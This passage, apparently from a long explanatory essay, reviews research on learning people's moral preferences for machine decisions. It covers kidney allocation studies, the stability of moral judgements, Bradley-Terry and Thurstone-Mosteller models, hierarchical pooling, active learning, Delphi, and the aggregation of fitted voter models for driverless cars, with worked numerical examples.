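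These rankings are fragile, because each rests on 20 answers for fitting and 20 for testing. For the typical person with a coin, the model based on two deserving patients gave the actual answers an average probability of about 44 percent. The near-tie model gave them 43 percent, the standard model 41 percent and random guessing 33 percent. The neural network was best for 30 people but did worse than random guessing for the typical person, because it had learned the quirks of the first 20 answers. The survey therefore supports the claim that a coin flip doesn't always signal a tie much better than it supports any particular alternative. (*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later offered language models the same coin.)

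### The same question in ten sessions

A person who only slightly prefers one patient may prefer the other the next day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and attributes reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Three were meant to be easy and three controversial. Many people dropped out, leaving 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

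The researchers measured a person's stability as the share of their choices that went to the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80 percent stable and has a response instability of 20 percent. The lowest possible stability is 50 percent.

People's answers were about 99 percent stable on the easy pairs. Instability on the controversial pairs was around 10 to 18 percent according to the abstract, but about 10 to 14 percent in the results for the four pairs that truly divided people. Stability also varied widely between people. On the controversial pairs in the second study, some people always gave the same answer and others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

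Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Excluding quick answers did not raise stability. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they gave their less usual answer (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair). The number of differing attributes also mattered little, since one easy pair differed on all five, as did the three controversial pairs.

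The difficulty of the choice explained more of the changes in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each attribute and used the weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the score gap was 0.43. Part of this relationship may result from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get weights that give those patients similar scores.

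The instability also makes narrow majorities hard to trust. On one controversial pair, patient A received 52.9 percent of all answers, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that A was really the group's choice. Wavering can change the winner when the majority wavers more often than the minority. If 55 percent of voters favour A and everyone gives the opposite answer 14 percent of the time, A still wins with 53.6 percent. But if A's supporters waver 20 percent of the time and B's only 8 percent, A gets 47.6 percent and loses.

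### Shifts in the fitted models

Six repeated pairs cannot show whether someone's whole approach has changed, so Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 percent of all possible pairs, not much more than the 73 to 75 percent for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from only 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated person's sessions agreed on about 88 percent of pairs.

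Boerstler and colleagues interpret the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated people never hesitated, and someone with constant weights who answers close cases unpredictably would also produce less consistent models. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a change in how someone decides from noise in their answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with far more people. They described patients by eight attributes, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, ranging from the easiest, where seven attributes favoured one patient and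 one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each.

Average response instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent depending on the pair, and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. People's answers were also less stable when they used more attributes, and modestly less stable when they took longer. This time, the researchers measured difficulty using weights from the non-repeated pairs, which removes the most obvious circularity in the earlier result.

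In a random utility model, noise changes the answer most often when two scores are close, so noise alone would make answers less stable on difficult pairs. A person whose weights never changed, but who had an 86 percent chance of choosing patient A each time, would look about as unstable as the average participant on Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs. Keswani and colleagues therefore seem too quick to conclude that, because the instability follows people's mental processes, it is more than random noise.

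A better sign of real change is that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would lower agreement by the same amount whether the sessions were two days or a week apart, while a gradual change in someone's views would lower it more over the longer gap. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explains very little of the disagreement.

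The researchers then divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

- The 147 people with stable answers and stable models started with fairly simple approaches and relied more and more on their most important attribute.
- The 49 with stable answers but unstable models began with more complex approaches and simplified them in the same way.
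- The 55 with unstable answers but stable models kept using many attributes and hardly changed how they weighed them.
- The 153 with unstable answers and unstable models also used many attributes, but the weights moved a lot from session to session.

These differences affected how well a machine could predict people's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on some of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among people who were unstable in both respects than among those who were stable in both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everybody's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

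When a network learned from one session and predicted later ones, its error rate for the most unstable people also rose as they answered more questions. This trend was clear after training on the first, third or fourth session and just short of statistically significant after the second. The rise was small, and after training on the first session it was roughly one percentage point each time the number of later questions doubled. A person's instability mattered much more than the age of the data.

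### Changing answers to sacrificial dilemmas

People also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save several people, as in the footbridge case. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not).

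Almost half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The share that switched sides ranged from 8 percent for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 percent for diverting poisonous gas towards one worker. The average reversal covered 3.56 points on a scale with six steps, so most were more than small adjustments around the middle. The earlier *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgements of sacrificial dilemmas.

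The 14 percent and the instability figures in the kidney studies measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often two answers differed, whereas the kidney researchers counted how often a person departed from their usual answer. Someone who gives their usual answer in eight of ten sessions will give different answers in about a third of all pairs of sessions. On the least stable pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two answers from the same person would differ about 20 percent of the time. By that measure, people changed their answers somewhat more often on the hardest kidney choices than on the average sacrificial dilemma, and much less often on the easy ones.

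Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their minds for a reason. If they had, the new judgement should last, but among the 241 participants who returned for a third round, those who had changed an answer were more likely than others to change again. Only 16 percent of people said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection did not reliably predict who would change. None of these tests is decisive, since people often misjudge why they changed an answer, but they all suggest that reasoning was not the main cause of the changes.

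### Inattention, near-ties and changes of mind

A changed answer may result from a lapse of attention, a near tie between the two options, or a real change of mind. If people weren't paying attention, a designer should discard the answer or use a training method that tolerates errors. If they really changed their minds, the new answer should replace the old one.

Near-ties are harder to handle. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday and still be following a consistent strategy. But the choice matters to the patients, and one of them would miss out on a kidney because of a passing mood. A designer who knew about the tie could have the machine hold an open lottery or leave the decision to others. Dropping such cases from the data would be a mistake, because close calls are the best evidence of where a person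 draws the line.

The stability score does not distinguish these causes because it ignores the order of the answers. Suppose one person judges the same pair in eight sessions and answers A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B, while another answers A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. Both are 50 percent stable, but the first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems torn. Repeating the pair within a session also helps separate the causes. If someone has changed their mind, their two answers within a session should usually agree, while answers from before and after the change differ. If the options are nearly tied for them, they should contradict themselves about as often within a session as between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues' second study and the study by Keswani and colleagues both repeated pairs within sessions, so their data allow this comparison.

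Researchers could separate near-ties from inattention by combining the two kinds of experiment and offering the coin flip on repeated pairs. People who waver because they are torn should often choose the coin, while people who aren't paying attention should also make mistakes on easy pairs. The form of the question has to stay the same throughout, because people can reverse their view of which of two actions is more moral when researchers ask in a different way, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues show in *Moral preference reversals*.

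Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. The people in Keswani and colleagues' study who came to rely on fewer attributes may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a machine should follow their later answers. But they may have just grown tired of reading about eight attributes, which would make their earlier answers better. At the end, the people with stable answers still rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected, which hints at fatigue. However, the difference between groups was barely significant, and two other ways of comparing what people said with what they chose found no difference.

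Choices alone probably can't settle this, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, did so by asking people to explain their decisions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their judgements between rounds to see whether reasons can change them. Researchers could also show people their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. None of these studies followed people for much more than two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect that changes may be larger over longer periods. A machine in use for years would therefore need new answers from time to time.

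## Fitting a model to one person's judgements

A designer can't ask people about every case that will come up. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest asking each person to compare a few dozen pairs of alternatives, then fitting a model that predicts how that person would choose between any two. They use a random utility model, as McElfresh and colleagues did for coin flips, in which the person picks whichever alternative has the higher score after random noise is added.

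### From features to a probability

The designer describes each alternative as a list of numbers, x. In a simplified crash dilemma, x might hold the number of people in a group, followed by a 1 if they are crossing lawfully or a 0 if not. The person's weights for these features form a second list, β. The alternative's score is β · x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.5 for each life spared and 0.8 if the group spared is crossing lawfully, and the car must hit either three people crossing unlawfully or two crossing lawfully. The score for sparing the three is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the score for sparing the two is 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8. The first score minus the second is −0.3, so without noise this person would spare the two every time.

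The Thurstone-Mosteller model adds noise from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Noothigattu and colleagues give the noise on each score a variance of ½, so the difference between two noisy scores has a variance of 1. The probability of choosing x over z is then

Φ(β · x − β · z),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. Since Φ(−0.3) is 0.38, the person has a 38 percent chance of sparing the three.

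The Bradley-Terry model uses noise with a slightly different shape. Its formula is the one for coin flips with the coin left out:

e<sup>β·x</sup> / (e<sup>β·x</sup> + e<sup>β·z</sup>).

With the same weights, the Bradley-Terry model gives 43 percent. In practice the two models' predictions differ less, because a designer would fit each model to the person's answers and the Bradley-Terry weights would come out larger. A gap of 0.48 instead of 0.3 would lower its prediction to 38 percent. Keswani and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry version to estimate how hard each person in their repeated kidney sessions found each choice.

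The weights have no natural unit. A weight of 0.8 for lawful crossing means that when the groups are the same size, this person spares the lawful one 79 percent of the time. Dividing 0.8 by 0.5, the weight for each extra life, shows that crossing lawfully counts for as much as 1.6 extra lives in this person's choices. They will usually spare the lawful group if the other group has one more person, but not if it has two more.

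These numbers depend on how the designer codes the features. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, counted each pedestrian crossing on a red light instead of marking the group once. If the example gave 0.8 to each lawful pedestrian, the two would score 2.6 and the chance of sparing the three would fall to 14 percent. The designer may settle, without noticing, the moral question of whether two law-abiding people deserve twice the credit of one.

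### Finding the weights

The designer sees only the person's answers and has to infer the weights from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make those answers most probable.

Suppose a person judges ten pairs of equally large groups and spares the lawful group in eight. If the weight for lawful crossing were 0.5, the probability of exactly these answers would be 0.69<sup>8</sup> × 0.31<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.50 percent. At a weight of 1.5 it would be 0.26 percent. The probability is highest, at 0.67 percent, when the weight is 0.84, so the estimate is 0.84.

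With many features, a computer has to search for all the weights at once. Noothigattu and colleagues show that this is easy for the Thurstone-Mosteller model because the logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so it has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

The method fails when a person's answers are too consistent. If the person had spared the lawful group all ten times, a weight of 3 would fit the answers better than a weight of 2, a weight of 4 would fit better still, and so on without limit. This happens easily when people answer only 13 questions about 20 kinds of character, as on the Moral Machine. To prevent it, designers can penalise very large weights or use other people's answers as well.

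### Scores for eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues used the most extreme form of the second approach, fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 choices that their 289 participants made about kidney patients. The model therefore describes the group rather than any individual participant.

They had first asked 100 other people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People listed age as something to consider 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependants came next with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

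Each attribute had two versions, which gave only eight types of patient, so the researchers could give each type its own score, p, instead of calculating the score from features. The chance that a participant picks patient i over patient j is then p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>), which is the same Bradley-Terry formula with p in place of e<sup>β·x</sup>. The last column of the table shows an alternative set of weights that keeps the patients in the same order but spaces them evenly.

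| Patient | Bradley-Terry score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drank, past cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
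| 70, drank heavily, past cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The model predicts that 66 percent of people, or 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), would choose the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over the 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer.

Such predictions only approximate the data. Freedman and colleagues give an invented example in which people prefer patient a to b 63 percent of the time, a to c 72 percent and b to c 58 percent. The fitted model predicts 64, 71 and 59 percent, because its predictions depend only on the ratios between the three patients' scores, and two ratios cannot match these three percentages exactly. The model also cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Scores always put the patients in an order, so the fitted model would not reveal such a cycle in the group's preferences.

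To use the scores, the researchers had the matching software run twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second considers only solutions with that many transplants and chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score.

They compared this software with the standard version in 20 simulations of five years each. The standard version matched about 62 percent of patients of every type. The new version matched about as many patients overall, but it matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of blood type AB, which are already hard to match. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore have a large effect on some patients' chances.

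### Why a 90 percent preference is not nine times the value

If people choose patient A over patient B 90 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score nine times as high as B's, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Noothigattu and colleagues deny that this means giving A the kidney does nine times as much good. They consider using such scores to measure social benefit arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. In that study, the top patient's score is more than four times the second patient's, and Freedman and colleagues say this shows only that people very rarely pass over the top patient.

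A choice probability measures how reliably people choose one option, not how much better they think it is. In the 54 to 6 vote in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment, 90 percent of people chose the same patient, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair would give that patient nine times the other's score. Yet when people could flip a coin between the same two patients, more than half did so.

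This hardly matters for a choice between two patients, because the higher score wins whatever the size of the gap. The size matters when the software adds scores up. Suppose it can save either the first and last patients in the table or the second and third. With the Bradley-Terry scores, the first and last have the higher total, 1.003 to 0.339. With the evenly spaced weights, the second and third have the higher total, 1.997 to 1.993, although the weights rank the eight patients in the same order.

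Freedman and colleagues repeated their simulations with the evenly spaced weights and found very little difference in who received a kidney. Misreading the scores would therefore do little harm in this system, but it could do a great deal of harm in one that weighed one patient against several. The top score of 1.000 is more than four times the second, so such a system would save one healthy 30-year-old over four who had once had skin cancer. The researchers had not asked people to compare groups of different sizes, so they did not let the scores affect the number of transplants.

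### Borrowing from other people's answers

One set of scores for everybody ignores disagreement, while a separate model for each person needs more answers than most people will give. Kim and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine to look for a compromise between the two.

They first reduced the number of weights by describing the characters and circumstances with 18 features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor", instead of valuing each of the 20 characters separately. An answer about an elderly man then also helps estimate how the person values elderly women. They next assumed that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country, and estimated the group's average and everyone's individual weights together. This hierarchical Bayesian model also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who place a high value on babies tend to place a high value on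 pregnant women, one answer about a baby will shift the predictions for both.

As an invented example, suppose the group's average weight for lawful crossing is 0.8, and people's weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One person's answers suggest a weight of −0.2, but there are so few of them that the variance of that estimate is 0.75. The model combines the estimate with the group average, giving more influence to the less uncertain of the two, and gets a weight of 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.55 for this person.

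Kim and colleagues tested the approach on data from 10,000 users. They fitted models to the first eight answers from each of between 4 and 128 people, then predicted each person's other five answers. The hierarchical model became more accurate as the number of people grew, but models that treated each person separately did not, because they couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model also outperformed two models that gave everyone the same weights, and Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage over the better of these to the fact that it allows for individual differences.

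In a separate sample of 1,727 American users, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50 percent. The model was fitted without response times, so this is some evidence that people find these dilemmas difficult.

Pooling can misrepresent people with unusual views. The person in the invented example leaned slightly against lawful pedestrians, but the model would predict a clear preference for them. That may well be the best guess from eight answers. But if the fitted models are later used to cast votes, the group will look more united than it is, and the people misrepresented will mostly be those who disagree with the majority.

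### Choosing which questions to ask

Asking better questions also reduces the number of answers needed. Once someone's answers suggest weights of about 0.5 per life and 0.8 for lawful crossing, asking whether to spare ten lawful pedestrians or one unlawful one would reveal little. A choice between three unlawful pedestrians and two lawful ones would reveal much more. Active learning automates this by using a person's earlier answers to select the next question.

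*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of active learning with choosing questions at random. One version selects the pair that the current model scores as closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian version, keeps many possible models of the person and selects the question whose answer should do most to narrow them down. The researchers tested both on simulated people, who answered up to 50 questions, and counted how often the fitted model agreed with each simulated person on 1,000 new pairs.

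When the simulated people had fixed weights and made no errors, both versions learned faster than random questioning. The researchers then made the simulated people more like real ones in three ways:

- **They changed their weights partway through.** With five features, the Bayesian version usually recovered and overtook random questioning again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit weights that no longer applied.
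- **They decided in a way the model could not represent,** for example by if-then rules or by using information that the model did not have. The further the person's method was from the model's, the smaller the benefit of active learning.
- **They answered inconsistently.** If the noise affected only the final comparison of scores, the Bayesian version stayed ahead even when the noise was large. If the weights themselves varied from question to question, neither version had much advantage over random questions.

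A designer can't easily tell which of these descriptions fits a real person, since a single changed answer doesn't show why it changed. People also waver most on near-ties, which are the questions the simpler version tends to select. Random questions seem safer until someone repeats the comparison with human participants.

### How people explain their choices

A model can predict someone's choices without following their reasoning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports 2024 interviews with 20 members of the American public on how they reason about kidney allocation. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing the allocation rules. They said which attributes should count, then talked through three choices between patients. Two of these choices had also appeared in Boerstler and colleagues' study, where many participants changed their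 answers to them.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple weighting. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One said that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when patients on dialysis begin to have little time left to live.

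The participants also combined attributes in different ways. One compared the years of life gained and considered dependants only if the patients were close on years. Another gave one patient three points and the other two, then checked that the more important attributes also favoured the patient with three. Two participants counted a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young.

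A model with one weight per feature will misrepresent many of these people. Suppose the model learns a weight of 0.4 per dependant for someone who cares only whether a patient has any. If two otherwise identical patients have one dependant and six dependants respectively, the model will predict a 98 percent chance that this person chooses the second, although the person regards the two as equal. Such an error may never show up in a survey where no patient has more than two dependants.

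While explaining their reasoning, four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients could change their choices. A survey that records only final choices would not capture these changes of mind or this uncertainty.

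The interviews give simple models some support. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weighted attributes came closest to their own. But none could give precise weights, and many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. People's explanations are also imperfect evidence of what drove their choices, and three choices per person are too few to test those explanations.

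### Models with rules and thresholds

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds some of these habits into a two-stage model. The first stage edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some", ignoring past crimes, or giving less credit to each further year of life. The second stage adds up the edited features for each patient and converts the difference between the patients' totals into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The model learns the edits from the person's answers, as a curve for each feature. The curve can be a straight line, a step or any other shape that never switches between rising and falling. One feature can also alter the curves for the others.

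Cousins and colleagues derive this form from conditions on how people choose. The order in which someone sees two patients should not affect the choice, and the chance of choosing A over C should follow from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. Together with a technical condition, these imply that every patient has a score and that the chance of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the features also affect the choice independently, the score is a sum of curves, one for each feature. If every curve must be a straight line, this gives the ordinary model with one weight per feature.

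They tested the model on real people's choices from Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, and on simulated people who followed rules that interviewees had described. The table shows the average percentage of new choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| One weight per feature (logistic regression) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
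| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

The two-stage model was clearly more accurate than simple weights only for the simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. For real people, the two were about equally accurate. Simple weights may approximate people's rules well enough on the patients in these studies, or real people may use such rules less than they say. We can't distinguish between these explanations from accuracy alone.

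The learned curves are more informative. In the model fitted to one real participant, going from no dependants to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and years of life gained counted only when a patient had no dependants. Simple weights could not have shown either pattern. The patterns resemble what people said in the interviews, but nobody asked this participant about them. Researchers could show people their own curves and ask whether they recognise them. That would be a much better test of whether the model describes their reasoning than another percentage point of accuracy.

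### Learning from written verdicts

All of these models need someone to decide in advance which features describe a case. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) presents Delphi, a system that avoids this step by judging situations described in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues merged existing collections of moral judgements into one training dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, and trained the model on it. They put a demonstration online, tested the system with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collected further human judgements for a revised version called Delphi+.

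Such a system can respond to situations that no designer thought to encode as features, but it lacks much of what makes the kidney models useful. In a fitted kidney model, a designer can see the weight a person gives to drinking and object to it, but a large language model has no single number for that weight. A verdict that an action is wrong also doesn't show how the person would weigh it against another wrong, whereas a pairwise comparison is designed to show this. And Delphi is one model trained on many people's verdicts, so it contains no individual models whose predictions could conflict or be counted as votes.

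*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, describes the system as trained on crowd-sourced judgements about situations to output moral prescriptions. The training data can show what people consider wrong, but it can't alone justify Delphi's answers, which are statements about what is wrong.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a similar objection to Kim and colleagues' model. The model infers how much value people implicitly place on different victims, but the builder of a moral machine would presumably want to know whether the machine is moral. The paper also takes Kim and colleagues to assume that people decide as utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. This second objection is weaker, because "utility" in a random utility model is only a score that reproduces choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues point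 out that such a score can just as well describe someone who wants to penalise patients for past misbehaviour. Even a score that fits that person's choices perfectly leaves open whether a hospital should follow them.

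## Letting models of people vote

Once a designer has fitted a model to each person's judgements, the models can stand in for the people whenever a new decision comes up. Noothigattu and colleagues built a program for driverless cars on this idea, in four steps:

1. **Collect.** Ask many people to compare pairs of alternatives.
2. **Learn.** Fit a model to each person's answers.
3. **Summarise.** Combine the individual models into one model of the whole group.
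4. **Aggregate.** When a dilemma arises, use the group model to work out how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

They meant the program as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid harming someone and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

### From 1.3 million models to one

The answers came from the Moral Machine, where 1,303,778 users had made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. The program describes each alternative by 23 features. Twenty each count one type of character, and the other three record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each user's answers, with one weight per feature and normally distributed noise.

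A car in an emergency doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. Suppose one user's model gives a weight of 0.5 to each life spared and 0.8 to sparing a group that is crossing lawfully, while another's gives weights of 0.7 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5. If the car must hit either three people crossing unlawfully or two crossing lawfully, the score for sparing the three is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the score for sparing the two is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7. The car therefore spares the three, which is what the second user would have chosen, but not the first.

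With more options, the car still calculates one score for each and picks the highest. This takes no longer for a million voters than for two.

Ideally, the group model would reproduce the whole mix of rankings that the individual models give, but Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate such a model. They matched the scores instead, and proved that the plain average of the individual models' weights brings the group model's scores as close as possible to the average of everyone's scores.

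### Why the voting rules agree

In the last step, the car picks the option with the highest score, so no vote seems to take place. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this by proving that almost any voting rule would accept the same option.

The researchers' argument starts from the noise in the group model, which makes the model rank the options differently on different occasions. They treat the probability of each ranking as the share of voters who hold it. If the model ranks the options A-B-C a third of the time, a third of an imaginary electorate votes A-B-C.

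The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of several options, gives convenient numbers. It fills first place by a lottery in which each option's chance is proportional to its score, then fills second place in the same way from the options that remain. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 1, an electorate of 60 would vote like this:

| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B swapped | Voters |
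|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 20 | B-A-C | 15 |
| A-C-B | 10 | B-C-A | 5 |
| C-A-B | 6 | C-B-A | 4 |

In every row, the ranking with A above B has at least as many voters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. When this holds for every such pair of rankings, A swap-dominates B. In this electorate, A and B also both swap-dominate C.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. In the earlier kidney example, 21 voters ranked patients A, B, C and D, and the only patient who swap-dominates another is B, who swap-dominates D. But in the Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce models, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower average score, because the noise is equally large for every option.

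The theorem covers voting rules that are monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in some people's rankings can't make it lose or make a losing option win. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so if two options trade places in every ranking, they also trade places in the result. Many common rules, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, meet both conditions.

To see why such a rule must accept A, suppose that it elected B but not A in the electorate of 60. Now suppose that just enough voters switch to reverse every row of the table: five from A-B-C to B-A-C, five from A-C-B to B-C-A, and two from C-A-B to C-B-A. These changes only move B up and A down, so under a monotonic rule A still loses. But the new votes are the old ones with A and B exchanged, so a neutral rule that elected B before must elect A now, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that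 the rule can't elect C without A. Since the rule has to elect something, A must be among the winners.

The three familiar rules confirm this. A has 30 first-place votes to B's 20 and C's 10. It also has the highest Borda count, with 81 points to B's 64 and C's 35, and beats both of the others head to head.

### Removing options

A car may choose among five manoeuvres before two of them turn out to be impossible. If the one it chose is still possible, it would be odd for the car to switch to another. Noothigattu and colleagues call a system stable if removing options never causes such a switch, as long as at least one winner remains.

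The Borda rule is not stable on ordinary rankings. Suppose one voter ranks five options X-U-V-Y-W and another ranks them Y-W-X-U-V. X beats Y by 6 points to 5. Removing U and V leaves the rankings X-Y-W and Y-W-X, and Y then beats X by 3 points to 2. The winner also changes from X to Y under the Copeland rule.

With the averaged model, removing other options can't change the winner under either rule, because the option with the highest score still has the highest score. That is an advantage for a system that will face many different sets of options, since people would find it hard to trust a machine that reversed its choices for no visible reason.

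### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested how well the method recovers voters' preferences from their answers. They simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features, fitted a model to each voter's comparisons, and held Borda votes on sets of five options. Votes based on the fitted models had the same winner as votes based on the true weights 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent of the time with 100.

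The task gets harder as the number of features grows. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 percent and 88.2 percent. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per voter, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit may be too few for accurate individual models. They expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters, but errors that most of the models share would remain.

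On the Moral Machine data, the researchers reported an accuracy of 98.2 percent for dilemmas with two alternatives, falling gradually to 95.1 percent for dilemmas with ten. Accuracy here means only how often the averaged model picked the same option as a Borda vote among the individual models, which the researchers estimated by drawing voters at random. Because the averaged model and the vote both rely on the same fitted models, they could agree perfectly and both be wrong if those models misrepresented the users.

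So the 98.2 percent measures how little the averaging step loses, not how often the car would do what people want. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not run their first test on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million users would choose as a group. They could have done a partial check by predicting answers held back from the fitting, as Kim and colleagues did with other Moral Machine data. Asking a new sample of people about new dilemmas would have been a better check.

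### One noisy voter in place of a divided public

The theorem about voting rules seems to solve a problem that social choice theorists have studied since Borda and Condorcet, but only because the averaging step has already replaced a divided public with one noisy voter.

The 21 kidney voters elect A under plurality, B under Borda and C under Copeland. Suppose each voter's fitted model gives the patients scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0 in order of preference, with gaps so wide that noise hardly ever changes anyone's ranking. If the 21 models voted, the three rules would still disagree. But if a designer averages the scores first, B gets 6.3, C 5.4, A 3.4 and D 2.9, and every monotonic and neutral rule accepts B. The averaged Thurstone-Mosteller model also ranks B above C about 80 percent of the time, although the voters themselves prefer C to B by 11 votes to 10.

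Because the scores in this example are evenly spaced, averaging them is equivalent to a Borda count. This would not be true with other scores. If the models of the eight voters who rank A first had scores three times as large, A would have the highest average and all the rules would agree on A instead, even though no voter's ranking had changed.

Averaging scores gives extra influence to people who answer more consistently, because their scores are larger. This is hard to defend as fair. Short surveys make the problem worse, because more people look perfectly consistent and get enormous weights unless the designer caps them.

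Averaging seems to have changed few outcomes in the Moral Machine data, given how often the averaged model agreed with the Borda vote. With two alternatives, Borda, plurality and Copeland all pick the majority's choice, so agreement in those cases should reassure supporters of any of the three rules. With more alternatives, agreement with Borda doesn't show agreement with plurality or Copeland, and Noothigattu and colleagues did not test either.

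They suggest summarising the public as a mixture of several models instead of one, which would preserve more of the disagreement. But their theory would then no longer apply, as they point out, and the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### Which rules withstand prediction errors

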